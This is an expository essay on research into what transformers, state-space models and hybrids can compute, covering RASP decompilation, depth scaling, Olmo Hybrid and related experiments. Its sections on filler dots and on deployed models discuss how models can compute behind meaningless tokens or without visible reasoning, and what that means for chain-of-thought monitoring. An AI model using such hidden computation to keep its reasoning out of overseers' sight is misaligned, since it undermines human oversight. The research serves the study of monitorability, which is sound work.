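*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova, Bhattamishra, Merrill and Hahn, 2026) starts from the weights of ordinary trained models. The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in D-RASP, a new dialect of RASP that weights positions in the same way as real attention. Each path that information can take through the attention heads becomes a variable. Most of these variables describe tokens or positions, which people can read, so the program does not get longer when the model's vectors do. Earlier translations into logic typically needed a formula for every coordinate of those vectors. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation.

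The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a model with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a model with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method therefore prunes next, using an optimiser to find connections it can replace with constants while barely changing the model's predictions. The optimiser works in stages, so it never has to write out the full program. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with ready-made operations such as "attend to positions with the same token". Both models shrink to equivalent three-line programs that compute the share of each character and output the most frequent one.

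One extracted program, which copies strings with no repeated tokens, has two attention steps. The first records the previous token at each position. The second finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token and outputs the token at that position. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. In this case, the lines of the program do correspond to computations inside the network.

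The team trained small GPT-2-style models, with at most four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the table shows the result for the model that performed best on longer inputs. Extraction counts as successful if the program matches all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Tasks | Model generalised to longer inputs | Program extracted |
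|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (sorting, copying, counting and others) | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated tokens, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. On five formal languages, the models generalised but the method failed because it could not make layer normalisation linear. One of these was the language of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. Extraction worked for depths 2, 4 and 12, so the obstacle at depth 3 was probably the particular model or the method, not the difficulty of the language.

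Choosing the best model for each task makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. The team trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks and could extract programs from 56 of the 80, including all ten sorting models but only one of the ten counting models.

Huang and colleagues argue that models which fail on longer inputs probably contain no short program. They also examined six models that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When the program had to match the model only at the training lengths, extraction became possible for three models and still failed for the other three. Extraction can therefore fail even when a model is reliable on the inputs it was trained for.

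The bracket results are also hard to reconcile with Li and Cotterell's logic, which cannot express brackets nested to a bounded depth. Their transformers reached at most 88% accuracy on two such languages, whereas all four bracket models in the extraction study scored above 97% on the longest inputs. But Li and Cotterell's models had to accept or reject strings of up to 500 tokens, while the extraction study's models were given only valid strings of up to 150 tokens and predicted which tokens could come next.

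### Large language models

No one appears to have extracted a comparable program from a large language model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find it plausible that such models contain small programs for individual tasks, and cite induction heads as a hint, but they have not tested this.

The nearest equivalent covers single attention heads. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that predict from the text alone which tokens a head attends to. On simple stories, the best program for each head overlapped with the real attention pattern by 69% on average in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B. Replacing a quarter of the heads' patterns with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as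 little as 16% on average.

Some of these heads were easy to replace because they did little. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The programs reproduce only the attention patterns. The original weights still determine what each head does with the information it collects and everything the feedforward networks compute.

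## Experiments on trained models: learnability, hidden computation and architecture

Merrill's theorems concern what some setting of a model's weights could compute on inputs of any length. A trained model has one setting and reads inputs of limited length, so one could fairly object that we can learn little from the theorems about the models people use.

The objection raises two concerns about different theorems. The first is learnability, which affects the positive results because training may never find the weights that a proof constructs. It doesn't affect the impossibility results, since they hold for every setting of the weights. The second is finite size, which affects the impossibility results because a transformer may still solve a hard problem up to some bounded length. Merrill has responded to both mainly by training models and measuring what they learn.

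### State-space models share the limit

Older recurrent neural networks (RNNs) update an internal state after each token, which suits them to state tracking but makes training slow. In a linear RNN the update is linear in the state, so training can run in parallel. State-space models are one family of linear RNNs, and their designers hoped to gain speed without losing state tracking. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that two well-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba, have the same limit as transformers. With log precision and a fixed number of layers, they can solve only problems in TC0.

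A state-space layer computes its state at position i as

hᵢ = Aᵢ·hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ·xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input vector and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. Written out in full, hᵢ is a sum in which the contribution of each earlier position j contains the product Aᵢ · … · Aⱼ₊₁. Threshold circuits can compute the sum in constant depth, so everything depends on the product. In S4 all the A's are the same matrix, and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute its powers. In Mamba, A changes with the token but is diagonal, so the product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers, which such circuits can also do. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, whereas the result of several rearrangements depends on their order. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the limit for Mamba to polynomially many bits of precision. An earlier theorem that state-space models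 can simulate any RNN assumed an unlimited number of layers, so it does not contradict the new one.

The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to let A be any matrix and depend on the token. Each rearrangement can then have its own matrix, and multiplying the matrices keeps track of the order. Merrill and colleagues built this variant of S4 and proved that a single layer can recognise any regular language. Training can still run in parallel, because a computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs.

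They then trained each architecture on the five-object problem, restricted to 60 rearrangements. The models had to give the running result after every token, which provides much more feedback than one answer at the end. For each input length, they recorded the smallest number of layers needed to exceed 90% accuracy.

| Architecture | Can a fixed number of layers solve the problem in theory? | Layers needed in training |
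|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | More for longer inputs |
| S4 and Mamba | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | More for longer inputs, but often fewer than the transformer |
| Ordinary RNN | Yes | One |
| S4 with token-dependent matrices | Yes | One |

The results fit the theory, but a control task complicates the explanation. The control task also had 60 operations whose order matters, but constant-depth threshold circuits can keep track of them. Transformers, S4 and Mamba still needed more layers for longer inputs, so the boundary between TC0 and NC1 cannot fully explain why depth had to grow. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures may express only part of TC0, or that a constant-depth solution may exist but training rarely finds it.

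Whether an everyday task is this hard can depend on how it is written down. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is NC1-complete if each move lists only a piece's starting and ending squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. Tracking objects in a story can be NC1-complete too, but one published test of this ability uses a format in which the task is not NC1-complete.

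### How much depth does training need?

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal measured how fast depth has to grow. They trained transformers with between 6 and 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. For each depth they took the best of several training runs and recorded n, the last position at which the model was at least 95% accurate. The results lie close to the line

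number of layers = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8

with an r² of 0.93 (a perfect fit would be 1). About five extra layers therefore double the length a model can handle. On this line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310. Extra width helped far less. In six-layer models, each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements.

The log-depth theorem uses four layers per doubling for an ordinary transformer and eight for a looped one, so the measured 4.8 is roughly in line with the theory. This is Merrill's best reply to both worries, because training found solutions of roughly the predicted kind and the theory was a useful guide at lengths of a few hundred tokens.

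The total number of layers fits the theorem less well. For 310 rearrangements, the theorem's construction needs 41 layers, but the trained models needed about 24. For 23 rearrangements, the construction needs 25 layers, but the trained models needed 6. The theorem guarantees that a certain depth is enough, but a trained model may need much less, so one has to test a particular model to learn where it starts to fail.

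Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that logarithmic depth is necessary and sufficient for learning such tasks, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. Their theorems show only that logarithmic depth is enough and that constant depth is not enough if TC0 and NC1 differ. The experiment covers seven depths and four widths, and other slowly growing functions might fit about as well as a logarithm over so short a range. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) more cautiously says the finding indicates that logarithmic depth "might actually be necessary" for training transformers to simulate certain automata.

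### Learning to compute behind dots

Learnability turned out to be the main obstacle to using padding tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to use padding, in this case a row of dots.

In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. With a chain of thought, it can write out the sum of every pair and then look for a third string that cancels it. Because the pair sums do not depend on one another, a model could also compute one at each dot and check them all in the next layer.

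A small Llama model with 34 million parameters and four layers solved lists of 12 strings with 100% accuracy when it could write filler dots before answering. Without the dots it reached 66%, even after training five times as long. In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero in a list it could decode only after reading the last token of the input. The best run in each condition scored 93.6% with filler dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with a chain of thought.

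To test whether the model used the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots. On an easier version of the task that needs no filler, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

The models learned this only with very specific help. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written chains of thought that listed the pair sums. When the team trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. When the team used chains of thought closer to human reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier results, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs and barely needed them in the ninth.

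The failures without dots also do not prove that the model lacked the expressive power. Pfau and colleagues mention an earlier heuristic estimate that even a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 strings. They consider this unrealistic because of learning constraints, and their larger model already failed on lists of 12.

The experiment shows overseers that models can do hidden computation behind meaningless text, but that this ability is hard to learn by accident. The models did not learn to use filler from examples of reasoning in which each step builds on the last, which is the kind ordinary text mostly contains. Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models from 2023, gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests. They expected later models to use filler if the training data contained enough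 problems and demonstrations that can be split into parallel parts.

### Olmo Hybrid: the theory at 7 billion parameters

The experiments described so far used small models and artificial tasks. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to the design of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid is a variant of Ai2's transformer Olmo 3 in which three of every four layers are linear recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and the fourth is an ordinary attention layer.

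A GDN layer stores its state as a matrix. At each token it multiplies this matrix by α(I − 2βkkᵀ) and then adds new information. Here I is the identity matrix, and the layer computes the unit vector k and the numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. If k is (1, −1)/√2 and α and β are close to 1, the multiplication swaps two columns of the state almost exactly. Without the factor 2 it could only average them. The factor gives the multiplying matrix a negative eigenvalue, so it can reverse a direction instead of only shrinking it. This is how the layer avoids the limit on S4 and Mamba.

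Recurrent layers are limited too, because their state has a fixed size and cannot hold every item of an arbitrarily long list, whereas attention can look back at the list itself. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of the two can solve a problem that neither type of layer can solve alone. The input is a list of bits, followed by five pointers into the list and a series of swaps among the pointers. The model must output the bit that the first pointer refers to after the swaps. The same problem arises in a program that swaps variables and then uses one of them to look up a list entry.

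A hybrid can track the swaps with GDN layers and then look up the bit with attention. A transformer cannot track the swaps at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured. An RNN cannot do the task even if that conjecture is false, because it would have to store the whole list before the relevant bit is known, and its state is too small.

Hybrids with polynomially many padding tokens can solve every problem in NC1, whereas padded transformers stay within TC0. The proof relies on Barrington's construction. The attention layers use the padding to turn the problem into a list of rearrangements, and the GDN layers carry them out.

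Small models trained on code-like versions of these tasks behaved as predicted. The transformer failed to track long series of swaps, and the pure GDN model failed to look up bits in long lists. The hybrid was almost perfect at both tasks and at the combined task, but without the factor 2, its accuracy on the hardest combined task fell to 57%. As with the dots, the models had detailed supervision, since the training programs for the two tasks with swaps included checks that revealed intermediate states.

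### Did the hybrid beat the transformer?

Olmo Hybrid learned faster than Olmo 3. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same prediction loss on web text with 35% fewer. Results on other tests varied with the stage of training. (Mid-training is a later phase on selected data.)

| Test and stage of training | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
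|---|---|---|
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Code, after mid-training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Mathematics, after mid-training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Science questions, after mid-training | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), after training on long reasoning traces | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| AIME 2025, final instruction-tuned model | 20.4 | 10.2 |

Olmo Hybrid was behind in coding after pretraining and barely ahead after mid-training, although one might expect its largest gains there because the separating problem comes from running code. However, the coding tests mostly ask a model to write code, not to trace what it does. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the weak results in competition mathematics come from reusing training data designed for Olmo 3 and from numerical problems in the software that runs the hybrid.

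The two models differ in more than architecture. Olmo Hybrid used a different learning-rate schedule, twice the batch size in mid-training, and an improved data mix that Ai2 had prepared for the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. On RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, it led by 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but it had also switched to a different method of handling token positions. With the same method as Olmo 3, it led by 6 points.

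A separate scaling study avoids these differences. The team trained transformers, pure GDN models and hybrids with up to about 1 billion parameters on identical data and fitted the standard formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid's B was 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. That is a difference of only 12%, but because the exponent is so small, it is worth about 1.8 times as many tokens if the other terms are equal. Merrill and colleagues project savings that rise from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion.

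The formula predicted the final loss of the 7-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.3%, but the hybrid's projected advantage over the transformer is uncertain. At a training budget of 10²² operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

### Why would expressivity help with ordinary text?

Few web pages require a reader to track swaps, so it is not obvious why the ability to do so should lower a model's loss on them. Merrill and colleagues answer with a simplified model of learning, which builds on work by Michaud and colleagues. It treats language modelling as a very large collection of separate tasks, some common and most rare, which a network learns one by one. An architecture can express each task with probability 1 − ε. If it cannot express a task, it can still memorise answers to common cases, but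 this takes more examples. In the version that best fits their data,

B ∝ (1 − ε)·T^γ + ε·T′^γ

where T is the number of relevant examples needed for an expressible task, T′ is the larger number needed for an inexpressible one, and γ is the exponent on the number of training tokens. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller B, while the exponent stays the same. The scaling study found this pattern.

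Merrill's most general reply to the learnability objection is in his 2025 dissertation, where he argues that designers should make an architecture as expressive as possible while keeping it trainable and scalable, then let training find the right function. According to classical learning theory, such a flexible model may overfit, but Merrill and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions anyway.

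The argument explains how expressivity could help, but it largely assumes its conclusion. If inexpressible tasks require more examples, having fewer of them must save data. The simplified model leaves open whether ordinary text contains enough tasks that a transformer cannot express for this saving to matter. Merrill and colleagues call their explanation plausible and warn against relying on its exact numbers.

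Their own comparisons of architectures give mixed evidence. Hybrids with Mamba layers, which stay within TC0, did worse than hybrids with GDN layers at every size tested, as the theory predicts. Yet the factor 2 in the GDN layers, which was essential for tracking swaps, brought no clear benefit on ordinary benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 bits per byte with the factor and 0.667 without it (lower is better). GDN may be able to solve some NC1-complete problems even without the factor, in which case its expressivity could still explain the hybrid's advantage. Alternatively, the advantage may come from something else, such as more stable training, since Olmo Hybrid had fewer sudden jumps in its gradients than Olmo 3.

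### Deployed models

Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

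This is compatible with a theorem that limits what a single pass can do. The theorem does not specify the length at which a given transformer must start to fail, and that length can be far greater than that of any input the model receives in use. Below that length, a model can improve a great deal without any change in what its architecture can express. Better training may find weights that make fuller use of the same layers, and extra layers raise that length exponentially. The theorem also sets no limit on problems within TC0, many of which are hard.

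The practical value of the limit therefore depends on numbers that the theory does not provide. The deepest models in the log-depth experiments had 24 layers. Extending the line from those experiments far beyond the data suggests that a model with 80 layers could follow about a million rearrangements. A language model trained on general text may manage far fewer, because the models in the experiments were trained only on this task and were given the correct order after every step. None of the experiments described here measures how much serial work a large language model can do in a single pass, and an overseer would need that measurement to judge which tasks force a model to write its reasoning down.

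Changes in architecture could make even a measured limit obsolete. Several developers have released hybrid models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear. Their recurrent layers resemble those of Olmo Hybrid but lack the factor 2, so it is unclear whether the transformer's limit on state tracking applies to them. In theory, the limit does not apply to Olmo Hybrid, so it could track a long series of changes without writing any of them down. Merrill and colleagues have not yet studied how the switch to hybrid architectures affects safety.
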